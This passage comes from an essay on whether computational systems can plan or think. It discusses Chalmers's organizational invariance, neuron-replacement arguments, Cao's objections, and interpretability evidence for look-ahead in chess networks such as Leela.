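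*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) gives corresponding figures for an automaton with 1,000 parts of 10 states each. The automaton has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and each must lead to the right successor out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The chance that an arbitrary set of states meets this requirement is below 1 in a number written as 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros. If the physical system also has 1,000 parts of 10 states each, the critic can choose from only about 10⁹¹²⁷ pairings, so being able to choose the pairing makes almost no difference. These figures show how many conditions a wall would have to satisfy by luck. They are not the probability that the wall runs a particular program, because its transitions are not random.

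Chalmers admitted that some false implementations remain. If every part of a system records the complete previous state of all the parts, we can again label the records however we like. But a system with three such parts triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. He thought a better definition would exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open. The definition may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move the same item of data between different locations, so the item has no fixed region.

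In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, arguing that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. The view that only the trace matters is somewhat appealing as an account of conscious experience. Tim Maudlin had asked in 1989 how blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change what the system feels at that moment. But transitions that do not happen clearly matter to planning. If a game-playing program rejected a move because it would lose, it would have kept that move had it led to a win. A recording of the program's search goes through the same states without rejecting anything.

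Shagrir points out that even under stricter definitions, simple devices can implement several quite different automata at once. Chalmers accepts this. One computer can run both a text editor and a clock, and our interests determine which one we describe, but not whether either is running. A version of the triviality problem has returned in recent research that matches algorithms to trained networks.

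### What organizational invariance means

Chalmers used this account of implementation to specify which replacements preserve a system's organization. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the system's causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one, and replacing sufficiently small parts with others that perform the same local function, as in Pylyshyn's example of neurons and chips.

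Most properties are not invariant. An aeroplane keeps its causal topology when someone moves it to the ground, but it stops flying. If engineers gradually replace the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, the system eventually stops breaking down food, because digestion depends on particular chemicals as well as on organization.

Chalmers argued that belief, learning and perception are different because we define them by their causal roles, as the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis had proposed. Systems with the same causal topology have the same pattern of interactions among their states, so if a state is a belief because of its place in that pattern, the corresponding state in another such system is a belief too.

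He made an exception for states that depend partly on the environment. Someone who knows that the local shop is open no longer knows this after moving to a town where the shop is closed, even if their brain has not changed. On some views, what a belief is about also depends on the believer's surroundings. In these cases, the organization contributes only what the brain would have.

The argument is short because it relies mostly on its definition. Anyone who agrees with Searle that understanding is more than a causal role will reject it. In a note he added in 2011, Chalmers himself wrote that computation alone could not explain every state that is about something, because experience and the environment also play a part. The argument is stronger for planning, because the conditions in Bush and colleagues' demanding standard, such as being influenced by one's plans, all describe causal roles.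 A system that keeps the same relations among its states still plans by that standard.

### When a simulation is the real thing

Searle had compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which digests nothing, while Wilensky had compared it to a simulated calculator, which gives correct sums. Chalmers proposed a general rule that a simulation with the same causal topology as the original replicates its organizational invariants, the properties that depend only on that topology, and merely simulates its other properties. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, because a hurricane requires wind and air. The rule clarifies what Searle and Wilensky disagreed about, but we can't apply it to understanding unless we already know whether understanding is an organizational invariant.

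In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) replied that computers can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. He treats cognition as a kind of feeling, so Chalmers's argument from causal roles does not apply to cognition in his sense. For states defined by their causal roles, Harnad's claim holds only if there is some causal relation that a computer can simulate but not have.

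Searle argued that computers lack such causal relations because programs are merely syntactic. Chalmers answered that a program is a syntactic object but a running computer is a physical system, whose circuits and voltages affect one another as neurons do. He applied this to the Chinese room by imagining tiny demons that replace a Chinese speaker's neurons one at a time, each playing the same causal role as the neuron it replaces. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbours, and so on, until a single demon maintains the whole pattern of causal relations among marks on slips of paper. Any mind that results belongs to the whole system, as in the systems reply.

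*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) describes a similar process with a computer. Microscopic robots intercept a neuron's incoming signals, send them to an external computer that simulates the neuron, and pass on the simulation's output. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, the software also takes over the connection between them, until no biological connection remains in use.

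Whether a digital simulation preserves the brain's causal topology depends on what we count as a part. An ordinary computer's transistors are connected very differently from a brain's neurons, but the simulated neurons can still affect one another in the same pattern, and Chalmers's definition requires only that some suitable division into parts exists. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, whose theory Shanahan criticizes, look at the hardware and conclude that even a perfect digital simulation of a brain would feel nothing. Judging by the hardware is less plausible for planning, because Player A compares the same moves whatever the layout of its transistors.

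### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers needed another argument for conscious experience because he did not think it could be defined by a causal role. He began with Pylyshyn's gradual replacement of neurons by chips. Shanahan lists three possible results: experience vanishes suddenly, fades gradually, or persists. It would be strange if adding one more chip ended all experience. If experience fades, then at some stage the person has only a faint experience of red but still sincerely reports a vivid one. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person who is functioning normally could be so mistaken about their own experience.

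This "fading qualia" argument takes its name from the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience. Its companion, "dancing qualia", supposes that neurons and chips produce different experiences. The series must then contain two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts, one of which sees red where the other sees blue. Chalmers imagined installing the silicon circuit beside its neural counterpart, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience alternate between red and blue. But the causal topology would stay the same, so the person could not react to the change or even think that something odd had happened. He found this absurd and concluded that the experience would not change.

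Critics have challenged both arguments. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima claim in *Let's Dance!* that the dancing qualia argument contains an equivocation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle does not guarantee that silicon can be conscious, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organization.

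Neither argument carries over to planning. Suppose a switch alternates between A's search routine and a stored list of its results, and we flip it repeatedly during a game. The search starts and stops, but the moves stay the same and no other part of A can detect the difference. This is not absurd, because a player has no special ability to notice how it reached a result. People who play by habit may also believe that they thought a move through. The argument from causal roles is simpler and does not depend on anyone noticing anything, but it requires the replacement to keep the steps that make up planning, and the stored list does not keep them.

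### How small is small enough?

The switch replaced a large part of A all at once, but storing results for more and more piles gradually has the same effect. If A stops following a line of play when it reaches a pile with a stored result, this is how many lines remain from 21 counters:

| Stored results for piles up to | Lines of play that A follows |
|---|---|
| none | 223,317 |
| 4 | 46,499 |
| 8 | 4,063 |
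| 12 | 355 |
| 16 | 31 |
| 20 | 3 |

The moves are the same in every row, and one more replacement would turn the last version into a table.

By Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, A still searches in the last row, because it compares its three opening moves by looking up where each one leads. Only the final replacement ends the search. But classifying each version only as searching or not searching misses how much A has changed. The original A looks as many as 21 moves ahead, while the version in the last row looks one move ahead and relies on earlier calculations for the rest.

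Chalmers's limit to "sufficiently small parts" is meant to prevent this. When a stored result replaces a whole branch, the interactions within the branch disappear and the causal topology changes. But the topology includes those interactions only if we describe the system finely enough. Chalmers asks for a level fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser. This leaves too much open for A, which we could describe as a pile, three possible moves, a result for each, and a choice. These parts determine every move, and the first and last rows of the table share them. At this level, almost the whole search takes place inside the parts that supply the results.

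A limit on how much of the system we may replace would depend on what we count. Storing results for the four smallest piles affects only 4 of the 21 pile sizes but removes almost four-fifths of the lines of play.

Limiting the size of each replacement doesn't help either. Once A has stored results for piles of 2, 3 and 4, its routine for a pile of 5 reads those three results and checks whether any of them is a loss for the opponent. Replacing that routine with a fourth stored result is a small change, but repeating it for each pile from 6 to 21 turns the search into a table.

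The limit must therefore apply to the parts of the original system, and it must also rule out combining those parts later and replacing the combination. In the story of the demons, the organization survives if the demon that takes over from two neighbours keeps up the signals they used to exchange, for example as marks on paper. If the demon reproduces only the signals that the pair sent to others, repeated mergers can end in something like Block's table.

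We still have to choose the original parts. We could count a part as small enough if it does none of the planning by itself. This gives sensible results but presupposes an account of planning. Someone who thinks planning is only making good moves can treat the whole of A as a single part, but someone who accepts Taufeeque and colleagues' definition will not. The answer then depends on the definition of planning rather than on the replacement.

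We can state the limit without presupposing anything about planning by listing every basic operation in A's program and allowing only replacements of single operations that preserve all the connections between operations. No sequence of such replacements leads to the table. But this rule also excludes harmless changes, such as having A try its moves in a different order. The rule can show that a close copy of a planner plans, but not whether a system with a different design does.

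### Egan's criticism

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, accepted for the sake of argument that Chalmers had answered Putnam and Searle, but objected that cognitive scientists do not explain the mind in the way Chalmers describes. Their models usually specify a mathematical function rather than a long list of interacting parts. In one model of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the hand must move by (3, 4). Rewriting such a model as a combinatorial-state automaton would add structure that the theory does not contain.

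Egan did not think that the rock example undermines these models, because scientists begin with an ability that a system evidently has, such as detecting edges, and nobody has evidence that a rock has such abilities. She also suggested choosing the grain so that a device's states differ in ways its user can detect. Even if a rock's quantum states happened to mirror addition, people could not use it as a calculator, because they could not detect those states. In the brain, the relevant differences are the ones that processes using a mechanism's output can respond to.

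This excludes the rock but does not limit the size of a replacement. The part of A that chooses a move uses only whether each result is a win or a loss, so it works the same way whether the results come from a search or a stored list. One could apply the test again inside the search routine, where each stage uses another's results, but only if one has already decided that these stages matter.

Egan also thought that the general view, which Chalmers called minimal computationalism, was too weak because it is compatible with almost any theory that explains the mind by causal mechanisms, and doorbells and mousetraps have causal mechanisms too. Chalmers's earlier discussion of digestion contains an answer. A stomach implements some computation, but a laptop could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. The same is true of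 a mousetrap. Chalmers claimed that cognition is different because any system with the right organization would have it.

This answers the charge that Chalmers's view treats the mind as nothing special, but it does not answer Egan's point about scientific practice. His 2011 note had already limited the claim about explanation to say that whatever has a mechanistic explanation also has a computational one. His claim that the right organization is enough for a mind does not depend on how scientists write their models, but applying it to an actual network does, because if a model of human planning specifies only a function, researchers have no human steps to compare with the network's.

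## 1999 to 2026: whether a neuron can have a working substitute

Pylyshyn's surgeons and Chalmers's demons replace neurons with parts that do the same job. Both stories assume that such parts are possible. Since the late 1990s, philosophers who draw on neuroscience have questioned this assumption, which is part of step 2 of the replacement argument. A neuron affects its surroundings in many ways, and perhaps only a neuron, or something very like one, can have all of those effects.

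### Hunger in people and octopuses

The dispute began over the evidence for multiple realizability. Putnam had argued that people and octopuses can share a mental state such as hunger although their brains are very different. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997; journal version 1999), Bechtel and Mundale objected that such arguments compare minds coarsely but brains in fine detail.

If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, people and octopuses both have it. But they look for different foods in different ways, so if we describe their hunger in more detail, it differs, as their brains do. Brains can also be described in less detail, and neuroscientists do this when they identify the same area in several species. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas and used the same numbers for the matching areas in other mammals. Bechtel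 and Mundale concluded that if we describe mental states and brain states in the same amount of detail, each kind of mental state will probably match one kind of brain state.

Their evidence is better for mammals than for octopuses or machines. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to the 1999 paper, objects that the relevant evidence is similar traits that evolved separately, not structures inherited from a common ancestor. McGrath and Russin see a further problem with artificial networks. If we call part of a network a prefrontal cortex because it does what the prefrontal cortex does, we have defined brain areas by function alone, which makes brain areas themselves multiply realizable.

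The objection about grain still applies to the replacement argument, which needs a substitute that preserves the causal relations thinking depends on. A substitute is easy to imagine if a neuron only has to fire when its input is strong enough, but preserving those relations may require reproducing much more of what the neuron does.

*Multiple Realizability* (Polger 2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an experiment in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could apparently still see. Sceptics answer that they saw much less well than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. On this reading, the auditory cortex was a poor substitute for visual cortex, and worked at all only by becoming more like it.

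### What a neuron does besides firing

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to the neuron-replacement story. Cao argues that neurons contribute much that is missing from the simplest picture, in which a neuron adds up electrical signals and either fires or stays silent, as a chip could also do.

Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue and changes how readily other neurons fire. Suppose neuron C normally fires when its input reaches 10 units, but nitric oxide from neuron A lowers the threshold to 8. If surgeons replace A with a chip that sends the same electrical signals along the same connections but releases no gas, an input of 9 will no longer make C fire. This can happen even if A and C were never connected.

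Neurons also change with use, a property called plasticity. Cao counts these internal changes as part of a neuron's output, because they affect how it will respond later. The chip therefore has to match a rule of the form

(output, next state) = g(input, present state)

and not just output = f(input). A chip with the right outputs but the wrong changes of state might pass for the original for a few hundred milliseconds and then respond differently. Cao allows that we might ignore plasticity over so short a time, though it may matter even then for keeping the system stable.

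A substitute neuron would also have to exchange chemical signals with glia, the brain's other main family of cells, as well as with other neurons. Glia called astrocytes help to regulate synapses, the junctions between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A 2013 study that Cao cites found that mice learned better after researchers implanted their forebrains with human cells that develop into glia.

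Cao argues more broadly that evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Dopamine is involved in reward learning, cognitive control and the regulation of blood flow, so a treatment aimed at one function can disturb another. For example, some patients with Parkinson's disease develop a gambling disorder while taking drugs that replace dopamine.

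An engineer could give the chip a gas sensor, a supply of nitric oxide and whatever else it lacks, but each addition would make it more like a cell. Cao makes a similar point about colour. The brain's greyish pink has no function, yet probably no set of green materials could do everything brain tissue does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate of the brain.

Simulating the chemistry avoids part of the problem. In a simulation of a whole brain, including its glia and blood vessels, nitric oxide could be a set of numbers, one for each small region of tissue. Only a partly replaced brain needs chips that can exchange real chemicals with living cells, so the objection is stronger against gradual replacement than against its end point. Cao answers that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation, and a mind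 has to keep pace with the world. The strength of this answer depends on whether the simulation must include individual proteins, and nobody has shown that it must.

### An objection that accepts functionalism

Cao does not dispute that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. She says her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organization have the same mental states. She doubts whether anything very unlike a brain could have the same organization as a brain.

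Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* contrasts Cao's view with the one Block defended in 2025. As Pelczar describes it, Block thinks that mental properties, or at least consciousness, require something that biology contributes beyond its function. If a silicon brain somehow reproduced every functional detail, Cao would have to accept that it thinks and plans, while Block could still deny that it is conscious. Cao's view therefore challenges claims about planning and reasoning more directly.

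Cao's view also makes functionalism much more restrictive about what can have a mind. The philosopher William Lycan observed in 1981 that "neuron" can describe a function just as "pain" can, but he thought it implausible to identify mental states with anything so specific. If having a mind requires every function of a neuron, Block's intelligent Martians may not have minds. Cao accepts that her view is chauvinistic in this sense, but she maintains that it is still functionalism, because she thinks whether psychology can ignore the brain's material is an empirical question.

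It is harder to say whether all these details belong to the causal role of planning or only help to keep a brain running. Caffeine blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical that cells produce when they break down ATP, and people can still plan after drinking coffee. A larger disturbance might stop them from planning, but something can be necessary for a process without being a step in it. A laptop may need its fan to run Player A's search, but the fan doesn't compare any moves. On Cao's account, a brain can't be divided so cleanly into parts that compute and parts that keep it running, since the same molecule can both supply energy and carry a signal. That is a good reason to expect difficulty in building a substitute neuron, but it doesn't show that a machine with a cleaner division couldn't plan.

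### Imitating one neuron

Neuroscientists have measured how hard it is to reproduce a neuron's electrical behavior. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes a 2003 result by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who needed an artificial network of at least two layers to predict the responses of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. One layer represented the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and the other represented the cell body. Early work of this kind reproduced average firing rates.

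In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron. They aimed to match each spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, to the nearest millisecond. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), the artificial network needed between five and eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain sciences centre at their university, gives its size as about 600 to 900 artificial units. Much of the difficulty came from one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough.

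Both sides can use this result. Cao can point out that a chemical detail made the neuron's function far more complicated. A defender of replacement can answer that a network with no receptors reproduced the receptors' effect.

A good average score can hide important errors. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) describes an example, using a computer model of a neuron from the hippocampus with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs. A simple two-layer imitation of the model explained 96 per cent of the variation in the cell body's voltage below the firing threshold, about as much as deeper networks did. Most of its errors involved spikelets, which are small jumps in voltage that begin as spikes in the dendrites. Spikelets had a large influence on when the neuron fired.

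Kim and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring spike predictions could not detect the difference, because neurons are silent most of the time. If a neuron fires in 5 of 1,000 milliseconds, an imitation that predicts all five spikes and adds ten false ones gives a false alarm in only about 1 per cent of the silent milliseconds. But two-thirds of the spikes it sends to other neurons are false, which matters more if it is to replace the real neuron.

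In all these studies, the networks imitated computer models of neurons, so they could not reproduce any effect of nitric oxide or glia that the models left out. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to replace detailed neuron models that are too slow for simulating large circuits. These networks do replace a component, but the component is itself software.

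In 2000, Attila Szűcs, Allen Selverston and colleagues tested an electronic neuron in the lobster's pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements. The device had firing patterns similar to those of the living neurons and exchanged signals with them in both directions. When the living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, connecting the device restored it. The device exchanged only electrical signals with its neighbours, so it did not need to do anything chemical for the rhythm to return. However, the living neurons still had their own chemistry, and keeping a rhythm is a much simpler task for a neuron than supporting years of learning and reasoning.

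### Noise, cell loss and larger patterns

A substitute may not have to match a neuron exactly, because neurons themselves respond differently when the same stimulus is repeated, and people lose neurons without losing the ability to plan. Pelczar cites a 2007 case report as evidence that normal cognition needs surprisingly little brain tissue. The patient, a French civil servant with a family, had an unusually thin layer of brain tissue around enlarged fluid-filled spaces. His IQ was 75, so the case is better evidence that a reduced brain can support an independent life than that it can support normal cognition.

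Tolerance of random faults doesn't guarantee tolerance of a fault that every substitute shares. Suppose 10,000 neurons represent a quantity by their average firing rate, and each substitute is typically wrong by 10 per cent in a random direction. The errors largely cancel, leaving the average wrong by about

10% ÷ √10,000 = 0.1%.

If every substitute fires 10 per cent too fast because it ignores the same chemical signal, the average firing rate is 10 per cent too high, however many substitutes there are. Substitutes that lacked the functions Cao describes would make this kind of error. Living neurons, partly with help from glia, can adjust their activity to keep it within a working range, and they might compensate while few of their neighbours are chips. Once all the neurons are gone, the chips have to make these adjustments themselves.

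Another reply is that the organization that matters exists at a larger scale than the single neuron. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whose 2018 review Cao discusses, compares the brain to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Descriptions of single cells or small circuits may miss the patterns that matter. Similarly, *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, a blog post on Bechtel and Mundale's argument, suggests that there may be many ways to assemble neurons into a region that functions as the primary visual cortex does. Cao doubts that such larger patterns can occur in very different materials. If they can, a substitute could differ from a neuron in many details without affecting thought. But its builders would then need to know which patterns amount to planning, and copying neurons one by one was supposed to avoid that need.

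Cao's doubts concern the full range of mental states that an animal has in ordinary life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about specific abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer functions matter. Hearing is an example. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained to recognize speech, and not to predict neurons, still predicted the firing of neurons in squirrel monkeys, with spikes counted in intervals as short as 20 milliseconds. The study did not connect the networks to a monkey's brain, so it shows a similarity in how the two process sound but leaves open whether a network could do the neurons' work.

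### From copied brains to trained networks

We would learn little about today's neural networks even from a perfect substitute neuron. Replacing a person's neurons one at a time, while keeping all their relations, produces an emulated brain, a copy of that person's brain in another material. Engineers trained language models and Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network rather than copying them from brains. Because the parts of these networks are not connected as a brain's are, no series of replacements that preserves a brain's organization at the level of neurons can produce one.

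The neuron-replacement argument therefore gives a reason to think that an emulated planner would plan. It supports only the general point that silicon may not in itself prevent trained networks from planning. Cao's objection applies to trained networks just as indirectly, because the fact that the Sokoban network releases no nitric oxide matters only if planning requires something that nitric oxide does.

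Pelczar describes how functionalists disagree about a robot whose artificial network gives the same outputs as your brain but works very differently inside. Mainstream functionalists would deny, or at least doubt, that it has a mind. Pelczar belongs to a minority who think that the right relations between inputs and outputs are enough for cognition, which raises the problem of Block's table again.

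A mainstream functionalist can also argue that some capacities have less detailed causal roles than a whole human mind does. Bush and colleagues' standard for planning concerns only how a system forms, evaluates and uses its plans, not spikes, glia or blood flow. Player A meets this standard while running on a laptop, and we can establish that it does by examining the program, without imagining any change to a person's brain.

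According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued that if two mechanisms do the same job in truly different ways, any laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. Planning, however, seems to support a useful prediction about systems with little else in common. Any player that searches, whether a laptop or a clerk with a pencil, should cope immediately with a change of rules like the one in the counter game.

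A thin role also leaves out much of what happens when people plan. They get tired, worry about the outcome and change their minds about what they want, and some of the chemistry Cao describes may be essential to that. A trained network could lack all of this and still plan by Bush and colleagues' standard.

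## 2017 to 2026: game-playing networks that choose moves without a search program

Players A and B from the counter game have real counterparts. Engineers have run search programs on many board positions, trained networks to predict the results, and then let the networks choose moves without the search program. This is whole-system substitution, but the network only approximates the outputs of the program it replaces, and nobody designed its inner workings. It might have learned to compare future moves or to recognize good moves on sight.

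### Playing with and without tree search

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a successor to its Go program AlphaGo. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero follows the same design, which combines a network with a search program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the network and the search program work together.

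1. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, called its policy, and a prediction of who will win, called its value estimate.
2. The search follows moves from the current position, favouring those with a high probability or good results so far.
3. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and this estimate counts for or against the moves that led there.
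4. After a set number of visits, the program plays the move it visited most often.

During training, each move's share of the search's visits becomes the target for the network's probabilities. The network therefore learns to predict in one pass what the search took many passes to work out. An engineer can then remove the search and play the most probable move. A program can also use the value estimates to choose a move, by rating the position after each legal move and playing the move that leads to the best one.

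Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared these versions in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles. The comparison also included their own new network and the engine Stockfish 16, which uses a different kind of search.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
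| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| New network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

A player whose rating is d points lower than the opponent's can expect a score of

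1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game. AlphaZero's policy is 693 points behind the full program, so it would score about 2 points in 100 games. Search clearly improves each engine. But Leela's value estimates without search solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with it, so a player's success at puzzles doesn't reveal whether it searched.

### Learning Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, they gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after playing it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions, and would have taken about 24 years without running Stockfish in parallel. The largest network, a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges each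 estimate fell into.

Stockfish did the search in advance, as Player A did when it filled in B's table. But the network can't be relying on a table, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. It also reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, likewise describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Training rewarded the network only for matching Stockfish's results, so "distilling" shouldn't be taken to mean that it took over Stockfish's steps. Its good play in new positions could also come from a large set of rules for recognizing strong moves, which would make it more like Player C.

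The network also falls 412 rating points short of the Stockfish version that produced its training data, and would score only 8 or 9 points in 100 games against it. Larger networks did better, but among networks with the same number of parameters, adding layers stopped improving performance at about 16. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

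The network sometimes fails to finish games it is winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, so the network rates winning in three moves about the same as winning in five. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can start one winning sequence, switch to another and never finish either. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by having Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves whenever the network rated all five above 99 per cent. The program that played people therefore had some help from search in finishing games it was already winning.

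Even without that help, the system was "searchless" only in a qualified sense, because an ordinary program ran the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and played the move with the highest predicted value. This resembles the version of Player A that tries its three opening moves and looks up the result of each. By Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, it is a search over plans one move long. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's move directly, without comparing moves. In tests with small networks, it solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for the network that rated each move. The difference is only weak evidence that comparing moves helps, because the move-rating network had learned from almost 30 times as many examples.

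### Planning in a fixed number of layers

Ben Garfinkel and Joe Carlsmith, researchers who have written about the risks of AI, disagreed about whether a feedforward network can plan. Carlsmith had written that such a network could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip or design part of a particle collider. Garfinkel replied with the example of AlphaGo, which uses tree search to simulate where different moves would lead and choose better ones. He saw no sense in which AlphaGo did this without tree search, even if enough training could make it play as well as a person.

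Garfinkel thought that planners can improve a decision without learning anything new. A chess player who sees an obvious move can keep imagining how the game might continue and often find a better move. A network that chooses in a single pass cannot use extra time this way. He allowed that, on a looser conception of planning, the pass might carry out something equivalent to tree search. But planning usually takes many steps in sequence, the number of layers limits how many steps a network can perform, and eight layers seemed to him far too few.

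Carlsmith's own conception was close to the looser one. He proposed that a system plans if something like simulations happen inside it and help determine its output in the right way. He took Garfinkel to also require that the simulations improve the system's policy. One could test for this by presenting the same position twice and checking whether the simulations from the first time improve the second answer. Carlsmith accepted that even his kind of planning would be difficult for shallow networks in practice.

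Player A shows that the stricter requirement, as Carlsmith understood it, excludes too much. A searches to the end of the game, but if it stores no results, it will repeat the same work next time. Garfinkel's chess-player example suggests a weaker requirement, that more time should improve the current decision. Even this excludes A, which has nothing left to examine after one complete search. Carlsmith's conception is therefore a better definition. But improvement with extra time is still useful evidence, because a system that benefits from more computation must be using it.

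The limit on sequential steps also restricts the kind of search a network could perform. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are about 30³ = 27,000 ways to play the next three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. The version of Leela that researchers have studied most closely has 15 layers and holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in all. That is fewer than two for each of the 27,000 resulting positions. A network like this could examine several lines of play in parallel, but it would have to be far more selective than Player A.

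### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined this version of Leela without its search program. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, because these were more likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, the first move is White's knight to g6, the second is Black's only reply, capturing the knight with a pawn, and the third is White's rook to h4, which is checkmate.

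Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced one square's numbers in one layer with those from the changed board.

Replacing the tenth layer's numbers for the third move's destination, such as h4, typically reduced the correct first move's probability by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only about 37 per cent. Leela's choice of first move therefore depended on information about a square that would matter only later.

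In Leela, units called attention heads pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues found one head that often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. For each position, this head has 4,096 settings, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only the one for those two destinations to zero reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Other heads linked squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination, so that Leela could not use them to compute what a rook there would attack. Blocking the heads for whichever piece made the third move in this way had an effect of similar size in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested.

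Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third move's destination 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on an untrained copy of Leela, so the first probe was using something Leela had learned.

Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead and did not claim to have found search, because they tested only one line of play in each puzzle. Jenner explains in a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela could in principle examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line looked bad, though he suspects that it sometimes compares lines.

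A commenter on the post doubted that the experiments had shown even look-ahead. Leela might instead have learned a pattern in which the knight move works if the king is in the corner, a rook can reach the edge of the board and nothing guards h4. Interfering with h4 would disrupt its recognition of that pattern too. The commenter thought unfamiliar positions would distinguish the two explanations. If no training game had included a bishop dropping back to block the rook, a network that only recognized patterns would miss that defence, while one that looked ahead would find it. Jenner replied that memorizing one arrangement of pieces and running a general algorithm are two ends of a continuous range. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads helped in many positions.

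Both have a point. Interfering with h4 shows that the square matters to Leela but doesn't show how Leela uses it. But if a recognizer combines general knowledge of how rooks move with where a rook will be two moves later, and chooses accordingly, it is already predicting consequences. How general this ability is remains an empirical question, and the commenter suggested a way to test it. Engineers would train a network both to choose moves and to classify whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leave one type of checkmate out of the examples for the second task. A network that looks ahead should still recognize that type by following its own moves.

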